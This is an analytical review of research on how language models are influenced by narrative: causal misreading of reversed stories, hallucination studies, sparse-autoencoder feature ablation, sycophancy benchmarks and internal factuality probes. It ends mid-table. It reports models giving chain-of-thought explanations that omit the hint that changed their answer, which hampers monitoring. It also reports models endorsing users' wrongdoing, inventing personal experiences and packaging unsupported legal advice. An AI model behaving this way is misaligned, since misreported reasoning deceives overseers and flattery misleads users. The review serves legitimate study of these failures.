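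In one study, researchers made about 2,500 narratives and asked whether one event in them had caused another. GPT-4o did very well when the events were told in order and clearly worse when they were told in reverse, often treating the event mentioned first as the cause. The problem grew with the number of events. Telling the model to reason step by step, or showing it examples, helped little.

Yamin and colleagues got much better results by having the model write out the whole chain of causes, then taking the answer directly from that chain. With this method, the order of telling made almost no difference. When they gave the model both its chain and the narrative and asked the question again, the improvement vanished on the reverse narratives. The model could evidently extract the causes from the text, so missing information can't explain its wrong answers.

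They also tested what happens when a narrative conflicts with general knowledge. They used causal chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims from the web. In one chain, for example, streambank erosion leads through several steps to higher prices. A model had judged some of the links typical and others untypical. All the narratives mentioned causes before effects. A model wrote the first set of narratives, and the second set used sentences from the web. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

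| Question and method | Narratives by a model | Sentences from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Typical link, direct question | 99.8 | 90.9 |
| Untypical link, direct question | 67.2 | 52.1 |
| Untypical link, step-by-step reasoning | 73.1 | 57.6 |
| Untypical link, answer taken from the written chain | 98.7 | 93.2 |

The lowest figures should be read with some caution, because the web narratives join sentences that were originally about different things. In one, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and "these accidents" are then described as the leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. The expected answer is that fatigue causes the injuries, but a careful reader might object that young children aren't injured by tired workers in mines and factories. The first set of narratives avoids most of this problem and still shows a drop of more than 30 percentage points.

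The errors with reverse narratives resemble the confusion of "after" with "because of" that Barthes considered central to storytelling, but a model could learn to treat whatever is mentioned first as the cause without reading any fiction. Instructions, recipes and laboratory reports also tend to mention causes before effects. The errors with untypical links are even less specific to stories. If a model answers that erosion is unlikely to raise prices, it is relying on general knowledge, which is usually sensible, even though the question was about the text.

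Yamin and colleagues' narratives also differ from the Corvin Lamps case because they state every cause, so a wrong answer is a failure to follow the text. The story about Olsen's pride, by contrast, adds a cause that the text never mentions. A closer test would present the five facts about Corvin Lamps in several orders, with the dates unchanged, and ask why the company closed. If the model shifted the blame to whichever event came first or last, it would be using the order of telling to fill a gap in the evidence. The test would also need to let the model answer that the facts are not enough to tell.

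### Explanations that leave out the cause

A model can also give a plausible but wrong account of how it reached its answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is faithful if its steps match the process that produced the answer. Because that process is hard to observe, researchers add something to the prompt that could influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

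For example, a researcher asks a model which of four events did most to ruin Corvin Lamps, and it picks the loss of the customer. The researcher asks again, adding that an adviser at the bank blames the director, and now the model picks the director. If its explanation discusses only the dangers of refusing a loan, it has left out the remark that changed the answer. Over many questions, the result is a rate:

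Acknowledgement rate = explanations that mention the hint / answers that the hint changed

Suppose 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option, and 12 of those 30 explanations mention the hint, a rate of 40%. Models sometimes change their answers for no visible reason, so some of these switches may not be due to the hint. If five answers would have switched to that option without it, the hint caused only about 25 switches, and the rate could be as high as 12/25 = 48%. Researchers therefore also need to repeat the question without the hint.

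Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can use a chain of thought to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes this result and a test by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. The models could still reach the correct answer, which suggests that the answer did not always depend on the written steps.

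Newer reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length, do better. In a test cited by *Lie to Me* (2026), QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without such training. The test used only multiple-choice exam questions and hints that invite sycophancy, so it is weak evidence about open questions such as why a company failed. *Lie to Me* also cites work showing that a model can appear faithful but still omit key factors, which makes its reasoning hard to monitor.

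Researchers can find unfaithful reasoning without adding hints to the prompt. For example, they can ask whether the Rhine is longer than the Loire and, separately, whether the Loire is longer than the Rhine. A model that answers yes both times, with a different argument for each, can't be reporting one consistent comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithfulness on standard tests without added hints, and found that reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models but not entirely faithful.

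Both methods compare a model's outputs with one another and do not observe its internal process. An explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but the reasons it does give may also have influenced the answer.

Most of these explanations are arguments rather than stories, and causes other than a storytelling habit could account for them equally well. The model may have no usable record of what influenced its answer. It may also imitate the worked solutions in its training text, which justify an answer and seldom mention a tip from someone else. Tuning may add to this if raters prefer a confident argument to an admission that a tip influenced the answer.

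Researchers could test for a story habit here by adding two kinds of hint to the Corvin Lamps question, one pointing to the proud director and the other to the price of aluminium. They would compare only cases in which the hint changed the answer. If models' explanations left out the hint about the director more often, the models might be substituting a familiar story of pride and ruin. A general inability to report what influenced their answers would affect both hints equally.

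## Are false answers more story-like than true ones?

If language models fill gaps in their knowledge with stories, their false answers should read more like stories than their true ones. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) reported this pattern in *Confabulation*, a study of output that is false or goes beyond the source it should rest on, which is commonly called hallucination. They prefer the word "confabulation", which they define as an impulse to turn the available information into a self-consistent story, inventing plausible details where information is missing. They argue that developers should not simply try to eliminate this impulse, because people also make sense of events this way.

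### A story detector and three benchmarks

Sui and colleagues used three collections of conversational replies, FaithDial, BEGIN and HaluEval, whose creators had already separated hallucinated replies from truthful ones. To score the replies, they trained ELECTRA, a small language model, to detect stories using the Reddit texts in StorySeeker. Their narrativity score is the detector's estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is a story. This measures the detector's confidence, which may not match the average of agency, event sequencing and world making.

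The last column of the table shows each gap divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary within a group. In FaithDial, for example, the gap is 0.102 and the standard deviation is about 0.181, which gives 0.102 / 0.181 = 0.56.

| Benchmark | Hallucinated | Truthful | Gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.102 | 0.56 |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | 0.097 | 0.52 |
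| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | 0.017 | 0.11 |

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random hallucinated reply in FaithDial scores as more story-like than a random truthful one about 65% of the time. In HaluEval the figure is 53%, where 50% would mean no difference. The pattern reverses among HaluEval's most story-like replies, with a quarter of truthful replies scoring above 0.768 and a quarter of hallucinated ones above 0.759.

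Sui and colleagues also used logistic regression to predict whether a reply was hallucinated from its narrativity, counting partly hallucinated replies as hallucinated. The result gives the odds, which are the probability of a hallucination divided by the probability of none:

Odds of hallucination = exp(0.368 + 0.631 × narrativity)

A rise of 0.18 in narrativity, about one standard deviation, multiplies the odds of a hallucination by exp(0.631 × 0.18) = 1.12. If a reply's narrativity goes from 0.50 to 0.68, the predicted probability of a hallucination goes from 66.5% to 68.9%. The link is statistically clear because there are so many replies, but it would be almost useless for spotting a false answer.

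It is also unclear which replies this regression covers. The text names FaithDial and BEGIN, which together contain 23,842 replies, but the regression has 43,842 observations, which is the exact total if HaluEval's 20,000 are included. Combining all three sets would distort the result. About 87% of FaithDial's replies are at least partly hallucinated, compared with half of HaluEval's, yet HaluEval's replies are more story-like on average. A regression that ignores this difference makes story-like replies look less likely to be hallucinated than they are within each set. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that a 0.18 rise in story-likeness would multiply the odds of hallucination by about 1.7 in FaithDial alone and 1.14 in HaluEval alone. The published coefficient therefore probably understates the link in FaithDial.

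The argument that hallucinations have value rests partly on a second regression, in which more narrative replies also got higher coherence scores from an automatic grader. But narrativity explained almost none of the variation in coherence (a pseudo-R² of 0.004, where 0 means none). Coherence may also make a false answer harder to notice. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments with people could show whether users benefit from such answers.

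### Many of the hallucinations came from people

For *FaithDial*, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) hired workers to find and rewrite unsupported statements in Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of human-written conversations. In each conversation, one person asks about a topic and another, the "wizard", answers with the help of Wikipedia passages. In one, someone who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard replies, "I absolutely love to surf", and later mentions "a little hidden cove near me". The workers marked both replies as at least partly hallucinated because the Wikipedia passages contained nothing about the wizard's life. In the edited version, the wizard is a bot that explains it cannot surf and offers a fact about surfers instead.

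The person who wrote the original may well surf near a hidden cove, but the claim would still count as a hallucination if the supplied passage couldn't verify it. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) defines a hallucination as anything the passage cannot verify, even if it is true, and explicitly includes personal opinions, feelings and experiences. This is a sensible rule for a bot that should stick to its source, but it means FaithDial compares supported statements with unsupported ones rather than true ones with false ones.

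The rule alone could also create a link between hallucination and storytelling. In the three dialogue collections that Dziri and colleagues examined, between 50.9% and 61.5% of people's hallucinations disclosed something personal, while faithful replies mostly passed on facts. A detector trained on Reddit posts may well score "I love to surf" as more story-like than a definition of surfing, whether or not the statement is true.

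Sui and colleagues counted every reply without a hallucination label as truthful, including generic ones such as "Sounds good" that could hardly have been stories. In the three collections, generic replies made up about 14%, 39% and 35% of the expert-labelled human replies without hallucinations. Leaving them out would be an easy way to check how much of the gap they cause.

For BEGIN, Sui and colleagues cite the study that examined the three collections. For each collection, its experts labelled 200 replies written by people and 200 from each of three models, GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL, or about 2,400 replies in all. The models predate today's assistants. CTRL's training discouraged first-person pronouns and encouraged overlap with the source text, so it often copied long stretches of the Wikipedia passage. By the published percentages, CTRL wrote about 44% of all the replies that their source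 texts fully supported. Comparing supported with unsupported replies in this set therefore partly means comparing CTRL with people and the other two models.

HaluEval has by far the smallest gap of the three benchmarks, and it is the only one whose hallucinations all come from an assistant, ChatGPT. It pairs plausible false replies with correct ones, and those false replies may not represent the mistakes ChatGPT makes when its task is to answer correctly.

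### Longer and more specific replies have more ways to be wrong

The regression had no other predictors, so it could not separate narrativity from length or detail. Suppose that each detail in a reply has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others. A reply with one detail then has a 10% chance of containing something unsupported, while a reply with five has a 41% chance:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

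Stories tend to be specific. "The customer left in March" contains two details about Corvin Lamps, while "The customer stormed out of a tense meeting in March" contains at least four. The second sentence is more story-like and more likely to be wrong, but a list of four exact prices would have the same kind of risk without being a story.

Length need not work in this direction. In the surfing conversation, the edited reply is nearly twice as long as the original because the bot apologises and explains itself. Sui and colleagues compared FaithDial's hallucinated replies with their edited versions and found the originals generally more narrative. This comparison keeps the conversation the same, but the workers both removed unsupported claims and changed the speaker from a person to a bot.

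A fairer comparison would use ordinary mistakes by current assistants, leave out personal remarks, and match true and false answers for length and number of claims. Researchers would also need a detector tested on short replies. FaithDial's edited replies average about 20 tokens, far fewer than any text in StorySeeker. On longer texts, the candidate detectors ranked a random story above a random non-story 81% to 85% of the time. Sui and colleagues chose one of these detectors by reading its classifications of dialogue, but they report no accuracy figure for dialogue.

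### Models learned to invent a personal life

The human replies offer some of the clearest evidence that models can pick up a habit from their training text. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 62.0% of the human replies were at least partly hallucinated, and 19.7% were fully hallucinated. When Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on this dataset, the figures for its replies were 81.2% and 66.0%. GPT-2 and DoHA both used personal disclosure more than people did, so they exaggerated the habit as well as reproducing it.

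FaithDial allows a more direct test, because researchers can train the same model on either the original replies or the edited ones. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues did this with the model T5 and asked people to judge 200 replies from each version. The judges found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from the version trained on the original replies and in 23.2% from the version trained on FaithDial. In one example, a user asks whether the model has ever considered becoming a paramedic. A version of T5 trained on the originals answers that it is a nurse and finds the hospital tiring, while one trained on FaithDial says that it is a bot and describes what paramedics do.

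In this experiment, changing the training text changed the model's behaviour. But the experiment covers only later training on a narrow set of conversations, so it leaves open how much models pick up from the broad mixture used in pre-training. The workers' edits also changed more than the anecdotes, and nobody measured narrativity. People rated the FaithDial version's replies as more engaging, but they rated engagement only for faithful replies. We therefore can't use the scores to judge whether hallucinations make conversations better, because we don't know how much users would have liked the imaginary nurse.

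### Switching off the features that respond to stories

A correlation between narrativity and hallucination cannot show that the same processes inside a model produce both. Liu and colleagues looked for a causal link by changing the internal activity of models. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. A single number often plays a part in several unrelated patterns, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that learns to rewrite the list as a sum of patterns called features, only a few of which are active at once:

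x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here x is the model's activity, b is a constant, d₁ is the first feature's pattern and z₁ is how active that feature is. Most of the z values are zero. To switch off a feature, researchers subtract its contribution from the model's activity. For example, if a three-number layer has the activity (10, 4, 1) and a feature contributes (6, −3, 0), subtracting that contribution leaves (4, 7, 1).

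To find features related to stories, Liu and colleagues had three language models score the NarraDetect passages for narrativity. They kept each feature whose average activity in a passage correlated at 0.5 or higher with these scores. This gave 1,211 features in Llama, 695 in GPT-2 Small and 2,529 in Gemma-2-2B. In each of these models, switching these features off harmed prediction more when the text was more narrative.

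According to short descriptions that another program had written earlier, one Llama feature responds to "expressions of personal growth and emotional experiences", but some of the features most strongly correlated with narrativity apparently respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences. Stories may simply have more short sentences than legal contracts or scientific abstracts. Switching off the whole set therefore removes some grammar as well as whatever the model uses to tell stories.

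Across 900 requests for stories and explanations, switching off the selected features lowered average narrativity by 1.51 points in Gemma and 1.25 in Llama, on the scale from 1 to 5. Switching off the same number of random features lowered it by only 0.39 points in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. Liu and colleagues left out GPT-2 because its texts were often incoherent.

One prompt asked for a story about repairing a bicycle. Llama normally wrote about a cyclist who swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls. Without the features most closely tied to agency, it gave general advice, starting with the statement that repairing a bicycle requires patience. Without the features tied to event sequencing, it wrote about a boy called John who has a flat tyre and wants to ride to the park, but hardly anything happens. Without the world-making features, it wrote a complete little story about a flat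 tyre and a ride home.

Other outputs were broken. When asked for a story about metamorphosis, Llama kept repeating that "transformation is a process of change". Without the narrative features, the share of texts that were repetitive or nearly empty rose from 8.1% to 14.1% in Llama and from 2.1% to 12.7% in Gemma. Excluding these texts hardly changed the average loss of narrativity, so broken writing does not explain the main result.

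### Did less storytelling mean fewer errors?

If the same features also lead models to invent things, switching them off should make true answers more attractive to a model. Liu and colleagues tested this with three benchmarks:

- TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model has to prefer the true answer to every false one, and guessing would succeed 22.6% of the time.
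- The FaithDial test contains 2,924 pairs, each with a hallucinated reply and its faithful edit, so guessing would succeed half the time.
- BEGIN contrasts replies by dialogue systems that the supplied text supports with replies that it does not. This version has 676 conversations and seems to differ from the set that Sui and colleagues used. Guessing would succeed 45.6% of the time.

Liu and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the answers supplied with these benchmarks, instead of having the models write their own. They adjusted for answer length and checked whether the true or faithful answer scored highest. The table shows the percentage of correct choices before any features were removed, then the effect of removing the narrative features. This effect is the change in percentage points minus the change caused by removing random features, with the margin of a 95%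 confidence interval. The first three rows are for comparison.

| Test | Gemma before | Effect in Gemma | Llama before | Effect in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of an English story | 82.7 | −9.1 ± 2.3 | 85.0 | −6.4 ± 1.9 |
| Questions about personal stories | 42.6 | −2.8 ± 2.2 | 81.2 | −1.6 ± 0.9 |
| Elementary science questions | 69.4 | +2.6 ± 2.5 | 86.9 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 25.0 | +2.8 ± 2.2 | 28.9 | +2.5 ± 2.2 |
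| FaithDial | 67.6 | −2.0 ± 1.2 | 68.0 | −0.7 ± 1.1 |
| BEGIN | 85.5 | +0.5 ± 1.6 | 85.8 | +0.5 ± 1.4 |

Both models became worse at choosing the ending of a story, as one would expect if the features help them follow stories. Results on the hallucination benchmarks were mixed. Both models became more accurate on TruthfulQA, BEGIN showed no clear effect, and Gemma became less accurate on FaithDial.

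The gains on TruthfulQA are the only support here for the idea that storytelling produces falsehoods, and they are small. Gemma's gain of 2.8 points is about 23 questions, and the model started barely above chance. Because TruthfulQA's false answers are popular misconceptions, removing the features may have made the model less likely to choose familiar beliefs in general, whether or not they had anything to do with stories.

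Liu and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and the more tests researchers run, the more likely they are to get a small one by luck. The published intervals imply p-values of roughly 0.01 for TruthfulQA in Gemma, 0.03 for TruthfulQA in Llama and 0.001 for FaithDial in Gemma. A strict correction for the six tests (two models on three benchmarks) would require a p-value below about 0.008, which only the FaithDial drop in Gemma would meet. TruthfulQA improved in both models, which is somewhat reassuring, but the result needs repeating on more models.

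The drop fits poorly with Sui and colleagues' account, because FaithDial is where they found the widest gap in narrativity. If Gemma favoured the hallucinated replies because they resemble stories, removing its narrative features should have made it choose them less often, but it chose them slightly more often. The features may also help Gemma process conversations, in which case removing them could make it worse at identifying a suitable reply for reasons unrelated to storytelling.

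All these results come from fairly small base models choosing between fixed answers. A model that prefers the true answer when it sees both might still write a false one when answering in its own words. Liu and colleagues caution that their scores don't show whether removing the features would reduce hallucinations in practice. To find out, researchers could ask models open questions with the features on and off, then check the claims in the answers.

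### One word for several kinds of error

The benchmarks may also disagree because they measure different things. A surfer's personal remark, a popular misconception and a false reply by ChatGPT all count as hallucinations, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same cause. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that 55 of them, including the one by Sui and colleagues, treated all incorrect outputs alike.

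Kim and colleagues use "hallucination" only for wrong answers that express no uncertainty. To classify these errors, they reword the question, change the instructions and vary how randomly the model picks words, without adding hints. If at least one version gets a correct answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark. If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call the error a confabulation. If no version gets a correct answer but the model expresses uncertainty at least once, they classify the case as expressed uncertainty.

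Suppose a model's training text included the five facts about Corvin Lamps. The model answers May when asked when the company lost its largest customer, but correctly answers March when asked in which month that customer left. The first answer is a semantic illusion, since the model could evidently produce the right month. None of the facts reveal who founded the company. If the model confidently names a wrong founder however the question is worded, that answer is a confabulation. The label depends partly on how many rewordings are tried, because one more might get the right answer. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings gave fairly stable labels.

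Their definition of confabulation does not mention stories, unlike the one Sui and colleagues use. But confabulations are the errors where a story could most naturally fill a gap. A model with no information about the founder might invent a poor childhood spent mending lamps, whereas a model that says May instead of March has only confused two dates. If storytelling helps to produce confabulations in particular, a study that mixes them with other errors could easily find a weak or inconsistent link between storytelling and false answers.

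Kim and colleagues did not measure narrativity, and their questions had factual answers too short to tell a story. Researchers could use their method with questions that need a paragraph-long answer, then compare confabulations with semantic illusions and correct answers of the same length. They could also switch off a model's narrative features and see whether it admits ignorance more often on questions where it used to confabulate.

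Semantic illusions and confabulations respond differently to correction. Seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

The wording of the instructions mattered too. When every instruction asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were confabulations, and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added one instruction telling the models to say "I don't know" if they were uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A single admission of uncertainty was enough to change an error's label from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, so the models may still have given confident wrong answers to most versions of a question.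 Even so, for many of these questions, a prompt that asks only for an answer explains the confident error at least as well as a tendency to tell stories does.

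## Do models take over the user's version of events?

People who ask a model for advice about a quarrel usually tell only their own side. Their account already has a protagonist, a selection of events and often a culprit, so a model that accepts it unchecked adopts a complete narrative framing without inventing anything. It may do this because of sycophancy, the tendency to fit answers to the user's beliefs. Researchers measure sycophancy by changing the user's stated opinion, challenging a correct answer, or presenting the same conflict from each side.

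### Changing the opinion or challenging the answer

To test whether a user's opinion affects a model's answers, researchers keep the question fixed and change the opinion. They might ask whether losing its largest customer ruined Corvin Lamps, adding "I think it did" to half the prompts and "I doubt it" to the other half. If the model says yes 80% of the time when the user agrees and 35% when the user doubts it, changing the opinion has shifted the rate of yes answers by 45 percentage points. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for longer conversations, credits Perez and colleagues (2023) with establishing that models can adopt users' views on factual, political and subjective questions.

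Testing a model's response to only one side of an opinion can mislead, because its answers may favour that side whatever the user says. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies and disagreed about as often with the reverse claim, so its answers consistently favoured books. On seven other topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it agreed with the user 93.2% of the time on average, whichever side the user took. It accepted fewer than 6% of false claims about well-established facts.

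In the second design, the model answers a question correctly and the user asks, "Are you sure?" *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses one such benchmark, SycophancyEval, which counts how often the model abandons a correct answer. As in the tests with hints, researchers also need to repeat the question without the challenge, because some correct answers are lucky guesses that would have changed anyway. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* compares three kinds of pressure: doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. Because "Are you sure?" doesn't offer a different version of events, this design measures how easily a model abandons its answer rather than whether it adopts the user's story.

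### One conflict, two tellers

Suppose that Ruth Olsen and her finance manager, Jonas Berg, fell out over the loan that Corvin Lamps refused in June. They agree that Berg had negotiated with the bank for three weeks, that Olsen turned the offer down without telling him, and that he then warned the staff that the company might close. Olsen describes herself as a careful director who refused to load debt onto a company that had lost 40% of its sales, and Berg as a subordinate who spread panic. Berg says that his weeks of patient work were wasted and that he told the staff a truth they deserved to hear.

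A researcher gives the model one version at a time, written in the first person, and asks which of the two was more at fault. There are four possible results:

| When Olsen tells it | When Berg tells it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berg at fault | Berg at fault | Consistent |
| Olsen at fault | Olsen at fault | Consistent |
| Berg at fault | Olsen at fault | Sides with both tellers |
| Olsen at fault | Berg at fault | Sides against both tellers |

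The score counts the model as inconsistent when it sides with both tellers:

Inconsistency score = conflicts in which the model sides with both tellers / all conflicts

If a model sides with both tellers in 27 of 60 conflicts, its score is 45%. Some of that could be chance, because a model that picked at random would side with both tellers a quarter of the time. It would side against both equally often, so researchers can correct for chance by subtracting the conflicts in which the model sides against both. If there are five of those, the excess is (27 − 5) / 60, or about 37%.

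The question has to make the model choose between the two people. If Olsen and Berg each ask "Was I wrong?", a model could answer no to both without contradicting itself, because it may be that neither was wrong.

A stricter version of the test shows the model both accounts and changes only which one belongs to the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 60 disputes, such as whether roommates should wash their dishes straight after dinner. Each dispute appears in four forms, which swap the labels "me" and "them" and the order of the accounts. The model has the same information every time, so it is hard to justify a verdict that changes with the labels. Showing only one account is closer to how people ask for advice, but the verdict could then also change because each teller describes the facts differently.

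The order of the claims matters because other biases can be mistaken for sycophancy. In an example from *Not Your Typical Sycophant* (2026), a user reports a bet in which a friend said the tallest mountain was Everest and the user said it was Kilimanjaro. The model declares the user the winner. The user's claim also comes last, so a model that tends to favour the last option would give the same answer.

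### What "49% more often" means

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image and not just a stated claim. Their paper appeared in *Science* in March. They tested 11 models on three sets of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human answer from Reddit or an advice columnist
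- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which had received the verdict that the poster was in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document

For the first and third sets, GPT-4o sorted the answers, and the team calculated an action endorsement rate:

Endorsement rate = answers that approve / (answers that approve + answers that do not)

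According to the abstract, models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which could mean a ratio or a difference in percentage points. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the counts needed to settle this. On the advice questions, the human rate was 39%, and the rates for the 11 models ranged from 77.2% to 94.3%.

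| Reading | Calculation | Endorsement rate for models |
|---|---|---|
| 49% more, as a ratio | 39.1 × 1.49 | 58.3% |
| 49 percentage points more | 39.1 + 49 | 88.1% |
| Average of the 11 published rates | | 87.4% |

The figure is therefore a difference in percentage points. By this measure, models approved more than twice as often as people (87.4 / 39.1 = 2.2). The body of the *Science* paper gives a gap of 48 points on advice questions, which matches the counts. The 49 may be an average over the three datasets, since (48 + 51 + 47) / 3 = 48.7.

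An endorsement rate of 87% is a share of only the answers that explicitly gave or withheld approval. The formula leaves out answers that were neutral or only implied approval, which made up 57% to 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human ones. In the preprint's counts, GPT-5 explicitly approved in 39% of all its answers, GPT-4o in 19%, people in 12% and the small model Mistral-7B in 11%. Models differed from people more consistently in how often they explicitly withheld approval, which people did in 19% of their answers and models in 2% to 7%. Much of the gap in endorsement rates between models and people therefore exists because models so rarely tell users that they acted badly.

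Cheng and colleagues had good reason to leave out the vaguer answers. Two people who sorted a sample into all four categories agreed only 49% of the time (Cohen's kappa 0.31). They agreed 84% of the time (kappa 0.67) when separating clear approval from clear non-approval, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs about as well.

On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases, compared with 0% for people. The human figure is zero because the team kept only posts whose top comment blamed the poster, so any model that sometimes disagreed with Reddit would score above it. Cheng and colleagues report that the result holds with other baselines, such as the judgements of paid online workers. But the posts give only one side of each conflict, so they can't show whether a model favours the user or is lenient with everyone. Telling the same conflicts from the other side would separate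 the two explanations.

Endorsement rates also varied widely between models. For the statements about harmful actions, the preprint reports an average rate of 47%, with a range from 22% for Qwen2.5-7B to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. The team tested the models between March and August 2025, so the results don't show how later models behave.

### What approval does to the person asking

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table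 shows how much an approving reply changed these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined conflict. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

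These numbers compare approval with disapproval, not with a balanced answer. In the live conversations, Cheng and colleagues told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Part of the difference may come from the critical model lowering people's confidence. The team also chose ambiguous conflicts for this experiment, so the critical model wasn't necessarily closer to the truth. The experiment shows that a model's verdict influences people, but it doesn't measure how often that influence leads them to the wrong conclusion.

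The first experiment also tested whether the effect depended on a friendly tone. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to sound like a close friend while keeping its content, so some participants read a warm approval and others a neutral one. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship, and it didn't change the effect of approval. The effect evidently came mostly from the content, "you were not in the wrong", so a developer who removed the warm phrases but kept the verdict should expect much the same result.

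Cheng and colleagues' control covers only warmth, not how confident the replies sounded or whether they told a story. With about 400 people per tone, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The control also depends on GPT-4o having kept the content the same across tones.

In the live conversations, the approving model also mentioned the other person less often than the critical model did. It considered that person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, while the critical model did so much more often. Leaving out the other person's perspective means that only the user's reasons appear in the story, which may be how approval makes people less willing to apologise. But the finding was exploratory, and the team did not vary perspective separately from the verdict. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing two approving replies, only one of which explains how the other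 person might see things.

### Longer conversations

Rigby and colleagues expect narrative patterns to grow stronger over many turns, when a user can add details, answer objections and build on what the model has already accepted. A single answer cannot show this, so researchers have developed measures for whole conversations.

*No Matter Who You Are* uses two measures in debates without a definitive answer. Turn of Flip is the number of turns before the model first changes its position under pressure, and Number of Flips is how often it changes. A model that keeps its position for three turns, changes it in the fourth and then reverses itself twice more has flipped three times. Because these debates have no correct answer, a single flip is not an error. It may be a response to a good argument, although repeated reversals are harder to explain that way.

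Long conversations also contain a lot of sympathy, which a crude score can wrongly count as agreement. *FIGS* therefore distinguishes acknowledging a user's concern from endorsing an unsupported claim. If Berg says that Olsen betrayed him, "That must have been painful" acknowledges his feelings, while "She betrayed you" accepts his account of what she did.

Legal advice allows a stricter check, because the client's story can sometimes be compared with a court record. *DLawBench* (2026) has models act as lawyers in multi-turn consultations. The models tend to accept the client's account and then find legal support for it, sometimes by inventing it. *DLawBench* calls the result "professionally packaged error". The advice sounds helpful and addresses everything the client raised, so someone who read only the consultation might think it had gone well. The error appears only when a grader compares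 the advice with the court record.

Syco-bench, an online benchmark, measures how far models go along with delusional statements that they should counter. It also tests whether a model sides with the user against a friend, mirrors the user's position, or rates an idea more highly when the user claims it as their own. Results on each test differ substantially between models.

Cheng and colleagues tested two widely used models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, by giving them the conversation histories from the live experiment, cut off at successive turns, and asking for the next reply. Both models approved of the user's actions about as often as the version instructed to approve. However, the histories already contained another model's replies, so GPT-5 might have behaved differently if it had taken part from the beginning.

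### When internal signs of factuality reverse

A conversation can also change how a model processes statements internally. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in, such as "No" after a question about whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether the answer was factual. In some training prompts, they told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give wrong answers. This was meant to make the classifier respond to facts rather than to whichever answer the prompt called for.

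The classifier gives each answer a score, φ, which is higher for answers it classifies as factual. The team summarised the results as a margin:

Margin = sum over all questions of [φ(factual answer) − φ(false answer)]

If the factual answer to a question scores 2 and the false one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 1.5, it subtracts 2.5. A negative margin means the internal activity for false answers now looks more like the activity that originally went with facts.

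Lampinen and colleagues inserted scripted conversations into the prompt as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was about the model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. In both cases, the margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation but stayed positive for general facts. Gemma's accuracy on the questions, in percent, followed a similar pattern:

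| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
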